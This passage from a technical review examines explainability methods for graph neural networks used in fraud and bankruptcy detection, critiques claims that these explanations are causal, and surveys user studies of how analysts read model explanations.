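The theorem doesn't cover this design, which uses soft weights and has no penalty for large explanations. But SEFraud also calculates its explanation from the whole graph, so the weights could encode a decision based on other parts of the graph. The second part of the loss doesn't prevent this, because it ensures only that the weights affect the prediction, as the violet node also did.

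The paper supports the explanations in three ways. One is the model's accuracy, which the paper treats as evidence that the weights are valid. Azzolin and colleagues' results undermine that inference, since their models often made accurate predictions while giving useless explanations.

Another is a test of the same weight-learning method in a simpler GNN, on four artificial benchmarks with planted patterns. Its AUC for ranking planted edges was between 0.958 and 0.998, higher than GNNExplainer's on all four benchmarks and PGExplainer's on three. The AUC measures overlap with a planted answer, and the test didn't involve the model that the bank used.

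The third is expert review. ICBC's specialists examined 100 randomly chosen customers or debts that the model had classified as fraudulent and judged the explanations logical and consistent with their experience. In one case, the main reasons were a shared equity interest with a known fraudster, a low behavioural score and a large overdue balance. The paper doesn't report how often the experts disagreed, or whether they would have approved of explanations from another method.

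All of this is evidence that the explanations are plausible. An explanation can satisfy experts and still leave out something crucial, as another of Azzolin and colleagues' experiments showed. Two models classified images of digits with near-perfect accuracy, and their explanations highlighted the digit, as a person would expect. When the researchers swapped the colours of two corner patches, which the explanations had left out, accuracy fell to 0.1% for one model and 3.4% for the other.

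ICBC could test faithfulness by deleting the equity link and checking the score, or by applying EST to the same 100 cases.

In SEFraud, the links may have mattered less than the features. On simulated ICBC data, removing the edge weights lowered the AUC only from 99.7% to 99.4%, while removing the feature weights lowered it to 97.0%. The bank's real data had about 86,000 nodes and 18,000 edges per month. Those edges could connect at most 36,000 nodes, so more than half had no links. The simulated links were relationships such as shared equity and card ownership, not payments. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a self-explaining model can trace a laundering scheme.

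### When the smallest explanation is enough

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, examines what explanations self-explaining models produce when they work as intended. The analysis assumes that the classifier applies the true rule to any subgraph it receives. This excludes private codes like "violet means 1", because a graph with only a violet node doesn't have more blue nodes than red.

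Under that assumption, they proved that several popular models minimise their loss by giving the smallest subgraph that produces the same prediction on its own, which they call a trivial explanation. A prime implicant explanation is stricter, because the prediction must stay the same whichever other parts of the original graph we add back, and no smaller part of the explanation can have that property.

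Suppose an account made five payments, three of them to known mules, and consider two possible rules for flagging it.

| Rule | Smallest explanation | Prime implicant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one payment went to a known mule | Any one of the three | Any one of the three |
| More than half of the payments went to known mules | Any one of the three | All three |

Under the second rule, one payment to a mule is enough to raise the flag on its own, because it makes up 100% of a one-payment graph. But adding back the two ordinary payments reduces the share to a third, and the flag disappears. The smallest explanation is the same under both rules, so the analyst can't use it to determine which rule the model uses.

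Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues proved that the two kinds of explanation coincide when the rule only requires some pattern to be present. This is encouraging for detecting laundering, since "contains a cycle" is such a rule. But the proof covers only positive verdicts. When a model clears an account because it contains no cycle, there is no cycle for the explanation to highlight.

Even then, the smallest explanation may not be fully faithful, because it must be necessary as well as sufficient. Under the first rule, removing one payment to a mule changes nothing because two others remain. Only an explanation with all three payments would score above zero on necessity. With hundreds of such payments, the most faithful explanation could be too long to read.

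Prime implicants can also be large, and finding one may require checking every possible subgraph. EST is an approximation that takes less computation. Azzolin and colleagues proved that if EST could check every case, it would accept all prime implicant explanations and reject explanations that are only the smallest. They leave open whether a prime implicant explanation could be useless.

The 2025 paper proposes a dual-channel GNN, which combines a self-explaining model with a simple linear rule. The rule handles totals and the graph model handles shapes, so a bank might use the rule to count incoming payments and the graph model to find cycles.

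On a red-and-blue counting task, the combined models learned to use only the linear rule, which a person can read directly. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar graphs. SMGNN alone scored 97% and 85% on two such tests, while the dual-channel version scored 99% and 100%. When the task required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, the models used both channels, and removing either one cut accuracy to between 50% and 60%. Results were less consistent on a benchmark of planted shapes, where the dual-channel SMGNN scored higher than the original on one unfamiliar set (82% versus 65%) but lower on the other (43% versus 62%).

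Dual-channel models may reduce the need for coded explanations, because the graph model no longer has to represent a count as a subgraph. But coded explanations are still possible, since the graph channel keeps an extractor and a classifier.

### Models without an extractor

*Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) generates counterfactual graphs instead of selecting subgraphs. It converts each graph into a list of numbers, replaces a few of them, and reconstructs a graph from the result. Comparing the two graphs is meant to show what would have changed the prediction, but the comparison depends on how accurate the reconstruction is.

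Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, instead built a model whose output splits exactly into contributions from its inputs. An ordinary linear unit multiplies its input *x* by weights *w*. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1 and calculates

output = |cos|^(*B* − 1) × (*w* · *x*)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *x*. If *B* is greater than 1, the unit responds weakly unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, so the output is still a weighted sum. This remains true when a GNN stacks many such units and adds up neighbours' messages. The final score is therefore a sum with one term for each feature of each node.

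For example, M1's score might be 3.0, with 2.3 from the shop, 0.4 from M2, 0.2 from V and 0.1 from M1's own data. The classifier and the explanation use the same calculation, so there is no separate extractor that could pass on a coded answer.

The next table gives the overlap (Jaccard index) between the highest-ranked nodes and the known answer. Each explanation had the same number of nodes as the answer. Integrated Gradients is a gradient method.

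| Dataset | B-cos | GNNExplainer | Integrated Gradients | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Molecules with a planted ring | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Digits | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

B-cos explanations took about a millisecond, compared with around 300 for GNNExplainer. With B-cos, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on one set of real molecules and from 0.79 to 0.73 on another, but it rose on the digits. The comparison with GSAT is uncertain because Groß and colleagues could not reproduce its published accuracy in their setup.

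They acknowledge that overlap measures plausibility, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the exact decomposition. The contributions do add up to the output, but an input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. For example, a single unit with *B* = 2, weights (0.8, 0.6) and inputs (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.96 and an output of 4.61, with 2.30 from each input. Setting the second input to 0 also lowers the cosine, and the output falls to 1.92. The drop is 2.69 rather than 2.30 because the second input also affected how much the first one counted.

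The method also has practical limits for a bank. It works only with GNNs that add up messages, not those that average them or use attention. It assigns contributions to accounts and their features, not to payments, so if V had paid M1 five times, the decomposition could show how much V's data contributed to M1's score, but not which payments mattered. To find that out, the analyst would still have to delete each payment in turn and rerun the model.

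## Do explainers that are called causal find causes?

Several explainers automate the test of deleting a payment and rerunning the model, and their designers call the results causal. Researchers use "causal" in at least four ways.

| Approach | What "causal" means | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Granger-style | The model's error rises without edge *e* | error(*G* without *e*) − error(*G*) |
| Counterfactual | The model's verdict flips without the edges in *D* | the smallest *D* for which verdict(*G* without *D*) ≠ verdict(*G*) |
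| Potential-outcome | The model's output changes when it receives subgraph *G*ₛ instead of an uninformative input | *Y*(do(*G*ₛ)) − *Y*(do(∅)) |
| Confounder-adjusting | Subgraph *C* predicts the label whatever the rest of the graph, *S*, looks like | Σ P( *Y* given *C* and *S* ) × P( *S* ), summed over *S* |

In the last row, *Y* is the true label. The other three rows describe changes in the model's behaviour.

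### Granger scores

The economist Clive Granger devised his test for time series. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past values improves a forecast that already uses the other's own past. Barometer readings Granger-cause storms, even though moving the needle does not cause a storm.

Gem, an explainer that Lin, Lan and Li published in 2021, applies the idea to GNNs. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, Gem measures an edge's effect by the change in the model's error after an intervention. It uses these effects and some expert rules to build explanations for a set of training graphs, then trains a second network to produce similar explanations for new graphs.

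We can calculate Granger scores for M2 with the earlier formula, logistic( −2 + 2*a* + 3*s* ). M2 is a mule, so the error is −log of the fraud score.

| Deleted link | Fraud score | Error | Granger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.953 | 0.05 | |
| M2 → S (shop) | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| M1 → M2 (transfer) | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The shop scores much higher. When the model's prediction is correct, this score ranks single edges in the same order as Fid+, because both depend only on how far the probability of that prediction falls when the edge is removed.

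When the model's verdict is wrong, the ranking can reverse. Suppose an innocent customer has the same two links and the same score of 0.953. The error is now −log(1 − 0.953), or 3.05. Deleting the purchase reduces it to 0.69, so the purchase gets a Granger score of −2.36. The transfer gets −1.74. Both links helped to cause the false alarm, but a method that keeps only positive scores would return neither. The bank usually doesn't have the true label and could use the model's verdict instead, but the score would then measure support for the verdict rather than error.

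### A Granger explainer on Bitcoin

*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (Nguyen, Boersma and Acar, 2025) applies Granger scores to Elliptic++, a public dataset of Bitcoin activity. Its model, SAGE-FIN, treats 822,942 wallets and 203,769 transactions as nodes and joins each wallet to its transactions. About 2% of each are labeled as fraud, and most have no label. To explain a prediction, the program deletes the edges within four steps of the target one at a time. It keeps the ten edges with the highest positive scores that form a connected subgraph.

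SAGE-FIN leaves out the time order that Granger's test depends on. Elliptic++ covers 49 time steps, but the model does not use them, and Nguyen and colleagues split the data into training and test sets at random. A highlighted edge could therefore date from after the event it supposedly explains. The model also does not process senders and receivers separately, because each node averages the messages from all its neighbours. Features such as the total amounts sent and received may still give it some information about direction.

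XGBoost detected fraud better than SAGE-FIN, with F1 scores of 0.887 for wallets and 0.920 for transactions, against 0.806 and 0.807. The real gap is probably wider, because SAGE-FIN's reported F1 scores are higher than both its precision and its recall, which is mathematically impossible. Its reported precision and recall give F1 scores of 0.788 and 0.772.

Nguyen and colleagues present the causal explanations as the main advantage that makes up for this lower accuracy. They describe two cases.

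| Case | All edges | Top ten only | Top six only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent wallet: probability of fraud | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Legitimate transaction: probability of being legitimate | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The paper says the ten-edge result "proves that these top 10 edges primarily drove the classifier's decision". The result shows only that those edges were enough to produce the verdict. The paper does not report what happens without those edges, or whether ten random edges nearby would have produced the same verdict.

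The wallet's six-edge result shows the risk of scoring edges separately. Each of the ten edges was selected because deleting it alone increased the model's error, which for a fraudulent wallet means a lower probability of fraud. But deleting four of them together raised that probability from 0.89 to 0.96, so an edge's effect evidently depended on which other edges were present.

None of this tests whether the highlighted edges caused any fraud. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Granger causality "is still based on correlation" and that hidden confounders could mislead it, but earlier in the paper they say they will shorten "Granger causal explanation" to "causal explanation". Their warning is correct about the causes of fraud, but it understates what the method can show about the model, because confounding can't affect a deletion test on a fixed GNN.

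### The smallest change that clears an account

According to *RACE* (2026), CF-GNNExplainer looks for the smallest set of edge deletions that flips the model's prediction. The answer for M2 depends on the bank's alert threshold.

| The bank flags scores above | Smallest change that clears M2 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Delete both links |
| 0.6 | Delete the shop link |
| 0.8 | Delete either link |

With a threshold of 0.6, the explanation is "M2 would not have been flagged without the purchase at S". This is true, but it sounds much like "M2 would not have been a mule without the purchase at S", which is false. Moving the threshold changes the explanation, although the model and the crime stay the same.

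*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts "truly causal modifications" with "many changes that force a prediction flip". An explanation with fewer changes is easier to use, but it may still not identify a cause. For example, an explanation of a fraud prediction could consist of a single snack purchase that had no part in the fraud.

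Deleting a payment from the graph can also describe something that could not happen. If M1 had never paid M2, M2 would have had no stolen money to send to X, but deleting M1 → M2 leaves M2 → X in place. To say what would have happened without the first payment, we need to know how the payments depend on one another. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) defines counterfactual explanations for such dependent inputs, but its definition requires a causal diagram of the inputs and the outcome, which a payment network doesn't supply. *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods for concentrating on flipping the prediction and neglecting whether the edited graph still resembles real data.

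### Evidence subgraphs for bankruptcy

*Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection via Graph Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines Granger scores with counterfactuals to explain bankruptcy predictions. Its graphs link companies to one another and to their owners, managers and lenders.

Their method, CF³, first scores types of chain, such as "one company invests in another, which supplies a third". A type scores highly if the model's error rises when all chains of that type are missing. The best types form a subgraph that serves as the correct answer in training. CF³ then trains a generator to select edges, and a second component to select company features, by minimizing

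loss = α × (error with only the evidence) + β × (distance from the Granger subgraph) + γ × (failure to flip the verdict without the evidence) + a penalty on large weights

Nobody knows the right explanation for a real bankruptcy, so Du and colleagues judged explanations by fidelity and expert opinion. Their version of Fid+ measures how often removing the explanation changes whether the model is right, which is the same as how often its prediction flips, because only two predictions are possible. Three senior financial experts also identified each company's main sources of risk. The next table gives results for one prediction model on a dataset of 3,976 small and medium-sized companies.

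| Explainer | Verdicts flipped by removing the explanation | Top risk source matched an expert's pick |
|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 2.6% | 62.4% |
| PGM-Explainer | 3.0% | 63.1% |
| CF² | 14.7% | 58.8% |
| GNNExplainer | 26.3% | 78.4% |
| Gem | 27.9% | 62.7% |
| CF³ | 33.6% | 85.1% |

CF³ did best on both measures, but removing the evidence it selected left about two-thirds of the verdicts unchanged. CF-GNNExplainer is designed to flip verdicts but almost never did. GNNExplainer, which is not presented as causal, flipped nearly as many verdicts as Gem and matched the experts' judgments far more often.

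We can learn little about the model from the expert test. Removing PGM-Explainer's subgraphs rarely changed the model's prediction, yet its top risk source matched an expert's pick 63% of the time. Agreeing with any one of the three experts counted as a match, so if a company has five possible sources of risk and each expert names a different one, a random guess matches 60% of the time. Du and colleagues also report a chance-corrected measure of agreement, on which CF³ scored 0.715, but they did not test random explanations.

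Du and colleagues' main example is a company called JLY. CF³ kept JLY's links to two bankrupt subsidiaries and to ZLS, a risky company that shares an executive with JLY. They explain that a poor executive would create risks for both companies. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the executive a confounder. If the executive is the problem, rescuing ZLS would not reduce JLY's risk.

They also conclude that a company that operates normally and avoids lawsuits over its debts "will not face the risk of bankruptcy". This is a prediction about what would happen if a company's circumstances changed, and nothing in the experiments supports it. Companies often face such lawsuits because they have already run out of money.

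### Averages over altered copies

Potential-outcome methods define effects as medical trials do: a treatment's effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with it and without it. In *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the treatment is feeding a subgraph to the GNN, and the control is an uninformative input. For M2, the shop link alone raises the score from 0.119 to 0.731, an effect of 0.61. The transfer alone raises it to 0.500, an effect of 0.38, so the shop link again ranks above the transfer.

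*CIExplainer++* (Caldas, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for the subgraph with the largest effect of this kind. Its explanations overlapped with the known answer by about 93% on two artificial benchmarks, 75% on a third and 17.5% on the MUTAG molecules. The paper claims to find causal influence on the model's outputs. That is the right claim for such a method, but overlap with a planted pattern doesn't test it.

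Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CastX* that effects measured on one graph are too unstable. They randomly add and remove a few edges to make altered copies of the graph, delete the edge of interest from each copy, and average the effects. A program trained by trial and error then removes the edges with the smallest average effects, one at a time.

Averaging can help when edges can substitute for one another. In the earlier model, where either link was enough to flag M2, deleting one link had no effect. If each copy keeps the shop link with probability 0.9, deleting the transfer lowers the score by 0.83 in the tenth of copies that lack the shop link, so the average effect is 0.08 instead of zero. Averaging changes nothing important in the additive model, where the shop's average effect is 0.47 and the transfer's is 0.24 if each copy keeps the other link with probability 0.9.

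Yu and colleagues also calculate a p-value for each edge. They pool the results with and without the edge, split the pool at random many times, and count how often the difference between the random groups is at least as large as the real one. CastX keeps an edge if its p-value is below 0.1.

It is unclear what this test adds. The effect of deleting an edge from M2's actual graph has no sampling error, because the program gives the same answer every time. The p-value describes a set of invented copies, and the researcher decides how many to make. The test also pools the results, ignoring which "with" result belongs to which "without" result. Suppose ten copies have scores of 0.50, 0.55 and so on up to 0.95, and each falls by exactly 0.02 without the edge. The effect is consistent, yet about three-quarters of random splits would produce a difference at least as large, so CastX would discard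 the edge. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a bond in a chemical group known to matter had a p-value of 0.076, which would have failed the more common threshold of 0.05.

The mathematical argument for averaging has a similar weakness. If each copy's effect has variance σ² and the effects have correlation ρ, the average of *n* copies has variance

σ² × ( 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρ )

Copies of the same graph probably behave alike. With ten copies and a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 9%.

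CastX did well in tests. The next table shows how reliably the GNN repeated its original prediction when given only the highest-ranked edges. Scores are averaged over explanations of different sizes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Explainer | Label in *CastX* | Molecules | Reddit discussions | Scenes in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Associational | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| PGExplainer | Associational | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
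| Gem | Causal | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| OrphicX | Causal | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| RC-Explainer | Causal | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| CastX without averaging | Causal | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| CastX | Causal | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Averaging raised the score by two or three points. The "causal" label did not reliably indicate better performance or a different method. PGExplainer, which lacks the label, beat Gem, which has it, on all three datasets. GNNExplainer also lacks the label, but it intervenes on the model too.

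### Dividing the graph into cause and confounder

CAL and DIR are self-explaining models that try to learn which part of a graph causes its label. Each splits the graph into a causal part, *C*, and a leftover part, *S*. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) says that DIR then makes its predictions depend only on *C*. According to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), CAL uses attention scores to make the split and learns to predict the label from *C*. It also learns to give the right label when the *C* of one graph is randomly combined with the *S* of another.

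This random pairing imitates Pearl's adjustment formula, which averages over a confounder. But *S* consists of recorded payments, so it leaves out H's recruiting.

The pairing also can't ensure that *C* contains the cause. Suppose a bank trains on 100 mules and 100 innocent customers, and *C* has room for only one kind of link. Purchases at S appear for 80 mules and 10 innocent customers, while quick onward transfers appear for 70 mules and 30 innocent customers. The model is right 85% of the time with purchases in *C*, whichever account supplies the transfers, but only 70% with transfers in *C*. Training therefore puts the purchases in the "causal" part.

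Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, criticize CAL for assuming that *S* has no power to predict the label. Their counterexample is that heavier molecules are often more toxic, although weight does not cause toxicity. They instead minimize

−I(*C*; *Y*) + α I(*C*; *G*) − β I(*S*; *Y*)

where I is mutual information. The last term rewards *S* for predicting the label too. This is more realistic, but it leaves little to distinguish a cause from a good predictor. Both parts earn credit for predicting *Y*, and only *C* pays a penalty for carrying too much information about the graph.

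Their causal diagram doesn't justify the adjustment either. They describe the problematic path as *S* → *C* → *Y*. If *S* affects the label *Y* only through *C*, there is nothing to adjust for. Confounding requires a route from *S* to *Y* that avoids *C*, such as *C* ← *S* → *Y*.

Other methods assume the causal structure more openly. *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (2024) builds a causal model from a node, its neighbours and some hidden variables. It proves that a neural network can represent the inferences that follow from an assumed causal structure, but with payment data, someone would first have to show that the links form such a structure. *CIDER* (2024) distinguishes explaining the model from explaining the phenomenon, and mainly attempts the latter. When no graph is available, it suggests starting with one built from associations.

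### When one variable stands for many payments

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference in Graph Representation Learning*, object to treating a whole subgraph as one causal variable. Causal inference usually relies on two assumptions:

- **Markov:** once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything it doesn't affect. This requires that no common causes are missing.
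- **Faithfulness:** the data contain no independencies except those that the Markov assumption implies.

Merging variables can break the Markov assumption by creating a loop. V's payment to M1 funds M1 → M2, which funds M2 → X. Suppose a model puts V → M1 and M2 → X in *C* but leaves M1 → M2 in *S*. Then *C* affects *S*, and *S* affects *C*. An ordinary causal diagram can't contain such a loop, and drawing only one of the two arrows gives the wrong independencies.

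The proof shows that merging *can* cause this failure, as the formal proposition states, but the paper's introduction calls it inevitable. The argument about faithfulness is also weak. It assumes that two variables inside the same merged variable are independent, but the new diagram no longer includes them separately.

Gao and colleagues prove that merging is safe under two conditions:

1. No merged variable that directly causes the label contains both a cause and an effect of some other variable.
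2. No merged variable combines direct causes of the label with anything else.

The split in the example breaks the first condition. Putting the transfers and the shop purchase together in *C* would break the second. But to check either condition, the analyst must already know a good deal about what causes what, which is what she hoped to learn from the model.

Without merging, every node or edge is its own variable, and somebody has to work out the direction of each causal link. If researchers can intervene on only one variable at a time, they need at least

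( *n* − *r* ) / 2

interventions, rounded up. Here *n* is the number of variables, including labels, and *r* counts the largest groups of variables in which every pair has a link whose direction is still unknown. Gao and colleagues take the minimum over all the diagrams that fit the data equally well. Intervening on several variables at once reduces the number.

They estimate that CiteSeer, the citation network, would require several thousand interventions. The bound depends on the structure. For 1,000 variables, it is 500 if they all have undecided links to one another (*r* = 1) and 1 if they form a single chain (*r* = 999).

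To test the theory, Gao and colleagues built artificial data from 26 molecular patterns, 15 ways to connect them, 25 citation rules and 24 ways to generate node features. They trained six GNNs, three of them causal, until each was nearly always right. Accuracy fell when they added patterns that correlated with the label in training but not in testing. It returned almost to its earlier level when they replaced those patterns with fixed, uninformative ones.

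Next, Gao and colleagues deliberately misclassified some of the misleading patterns as causal and left them in place. Accuracy fell further as the share of misclassified patterns grew. They regard this as indirect support for their conditions, but leaving more misleading patterns in the data should reduce a model's accuracy whether or not merging matters.

Models trained only on causal patterns did well on test graphs that contained only those patterns, but their accuracy dropped sharply when 70% of the test data was irrelevant. A model trained only on laundering transfers may likewise do poorly on a real account, where those transfers are mixed with shopping and rent.

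The causal models had no consistent advantage. On the artificial molecules, an ordinary GNN called GIN scored 50.5% and the causal model DIR scored 49.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On another benchmark, DIR scored 63.0%, compared with 36.5% for the best ordinary GNN. Gao and colleagues also propose a filter that shrinks unhelpful node features, which improved accuracy in nearly every test. They support the filter with a proof that a model which captures the true mechanism has the lowest possible loss. But a model could reach the same loss without capturing the mechanism, for example by relying on purchases at a shop where every money mule, and nobody else, bought snacks.

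### What editing the input can establish

Researchers can run a trained GNN both with and without a payment, whereas a doctor sees only one outcome for each patient. Jiang and colleagues call the output for the edited graph "essentially the counterfactual outcome", since the rest of the graph and the model's calculations stay the same.

Gao and colleagues' objection barely applies to this kind of measurement. Although V's payment helps to cause M1's in the bank, the researcher can delete either payment from the model's input without changing the other, so there are no causal links or loops between the inputs. She can also delete ten payments as a group and measure their combined effect with two runs of the model, as long as she states exactly what she deleted and how.

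The statement "deleting M2 → S lowers M2's score by 0.45" therefore still holds, and it is fair to call it causal. Trained generators such as Gem and CF³ only predict which edges matter for a new account, so someone must delete those edges and rerun the model to test the explanation. A claim to have found the smallest change that flips a verdict also needs a check that the verdict flips and that no smaller change would flip it.

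This evidence does not support claims about what causes the fraud. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) uses "causal-washing" to mean adopting causal terms without rigorous evidence, and it distinguishes causally inspired designs from causally validated discoveries. By that standard, SAGE-FIN and CF³ are causally inspired. *RACE* uses causal language more carefully than most, applying it only to artificial data whose generating mechanism is known.

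Validation could involve experiments, as it can in biology. Mesinovic and colleagues describe CausalBench, which uses data from experiments that altered genes to test methods for finding links between genes. In the first evaluation, methods that used the experimental results did no better than methods that used only observations, although artificial benchmarks had suggested they would. Later methods made better use of the experimental results and performed much better. Nguyen and colleagues and Du and colleagues had no such experimental data, only observational records of payments and companies.

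## Are investigators misled in practice?

No published study seems to have measured whether graph explanations give investigators, or anyone else, false beliefs about what caused a fraud. Only studies of people can show this, because readers may not draw the false conclusion that an explanation suggests. An analyst who sees M1 → S highlighted might suspect the shopkeeper, or she might assume the payment was for snacks. There are very few such studies, and the closest evidence comes from lay people reading salary predictions, ten people reading a citation graph, and three fraud analysts reading lists of features.

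### Where a wrong reading would do harm

If the model flags M1 and the explanation contains V → M1, M1 → M2 and M1 → S, an investigator could use that explanation in several ways.

| Task | What she needs to know | Wrong reading | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to examine next | Who is more likely than most to be involved | The shop took part, because the explainer highlighted it | The bank freezes the shopkeeper's account |
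| Tracing the money | Which payments could have passed on V's money | The highlighted payments are the whole route | The trail stops at M2, and X keeps the money |
| Writing a report | What the evidence establishes, and about whom | "The model relied on this payment" means "this payment was part of the scheme" | The shop's name enters a file whose readers can't rerun the model |

A correlation is good enough for choosing whom to examine. But 160 of the shop's 200 customers are innocent, and so is the shopkeeper. The bank would harm these people if it acted against them because of the highlighted link.

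An explanation may leave out payments that an investigator needs to trace money. In the earlier scoring formula for M2, the payment M2 → X had no effect on the score, so a faithful explanation would omit it, even though the money went to X. The investigator should follow the payment records instead.

Shahbazi and colleagues note that regulators require flagged decisions to be auditable and explainable, which gives banks a reason to copy explanations into their files. But the harms of misleading explanations are inferred from how explainers work. Researchers do not seem to have documented a case in which a graph explanation led a bank to accuse an innocent counterparty.

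### Office plants and salaries

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received a counterfactual for each factor. For example, they read that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

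Participants rated how well each factor predicted higher pay and, as a measure of causal belief, whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more. The group that saw counterfactuals gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups. The two groups that heard about the AI system did not differ significantly in their ratings of how well the factors predicted pay. Tešić and Hahn concluded that the counterfactuals had changed what people believed about causes in the world.

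A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations. Among them, recommendations fell to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction.

The effect in the first experiment was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in beliefs about prediction. The result is still worrying for fraud work, because "the model would not have flagged M2 without the purchase at S" has the same form as the sentence about the office plant. An investigator knows more about laundering than most people know about pay and might dismiss a snack purchase, but she would have less reason to dismiss a payment to an unfamiliar company.

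Participants in other studies have made similar mistakes. In *EUCA* (2021), some assumed that feature importance was causal. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that four participants took the sign and size of a feature's contribution as evidence of which way to change the feature. But a contribution doesn't show what a change would do. If M1's balance lowered its fraud score, a larger balance might lower the score further or raise it.

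*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. Counterfactuals were better than plain descriptions at helping people work out which features mattered to a system's decisions. This is compatible with Tešić and Hahn's result, since the same counterfactual can improve someone's understanding of the model while distorting their beliefs about the world.

### Ten readers of a citation graph

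Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, studied what makes people accept a graph explanation. They considered two properties. An explanation has high simulatability if it is small and the model's output on it is close to the output on the whole graph. They measured that closeness as

ν(*G*ₛ) = −( KL( *y* ‖ *y*ₛ ) + KL( *y*ₛ ‖ *y* ) )

where *y* and *y*ₛ are the predicted probabilities for the whole graph and the subgraph, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A perfect match scores 0.

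Counterfactual relevance is how much removing part of the explanation changes ν, divided by the size of that part. A single edge therefore scores higher than ten edges that together change the prediction by the same amount.

The study used five papers from the Cora citation network. Each paper had one explanation with high simulatability and one with low. Each explanation had two reduced versions, one missing a relevant part and the other a less relevant part. Participants saw charts of the model's predictions for every version. On a five-point scale, they rated how well the explanation reproduced the original prediction, how important each missing part was, and whether they would accept the explanation's probabilities in place of the originals. After dropping one outlier, Liu and colleagues had ratings from ten people on ten cases.

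People accepted explanations with high simulatability much more readily, and high counterfactual relevance increased acceptance further. They were also more convinced that the more relevant part was "the cause". The reported p-values are tiny, but the tests seem to treat 100 ratings from ten people as independent, which would make the p-values too small.

The participants were also mostly right. They could see the prediction change when a part disappeared, so the part they chose was a cause of the prediction. They were not asked what had caused a paper to belong to its field.

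The shop link would probably convince such readers, because it alone nearly reproduces M1's score and removing it cuts the score sharply. We can't tell from the study whether they would then suspect the shop.

Liu and colleagues themselves warn that, because of confounders inside the GNN, "the cause" may not be the true one. Their example is a node's own data, which affect both its neighbour's internal state and its own prediction. But confounding can't affect a deletion test on a fixed GNN. A better reason for caution is that some parts of the graph can substitute for others.

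Later work on graph explanations has mostly measured what people like. *GnnXemplar* (2025) asked participants whether a subgraph or a text better helped them understand a model, and told them there were no right or wrong answers. In *GraphXAIN* (2024), adding stories written by a language model to GNNExplainer's output raised all eight ratings in a survey of machine-learning researchers and practitioners, including trust and convincingness, though false stories might have raised them too.

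*InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) is more useful to an investigator because it lets her edit the graph and watch the prediction change. She could delete M1 → S to check whether the model relied on it.

### Fraud analysts at work

The best experiments with professionals are several years old and did not use graphs. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked fraud analysts to review online purchases using the purchase data alone, the data and a model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. These explainers list the features that pushed the score up or down. Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy.

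A follow-up with the same three analysts reached a different conclusion. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, point out that half of the purchases in the earlier study were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts normally review. Their follow-up used the 15% rate, let analysts escalate difficult cases to a senior colleague, and included 500 purchases under each condition. It also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

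The main measure was regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Blocking an honest $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, because the customer might pay another way or never return. Letting a fraudulent $100 purchase through counted as a $300 loss.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
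| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

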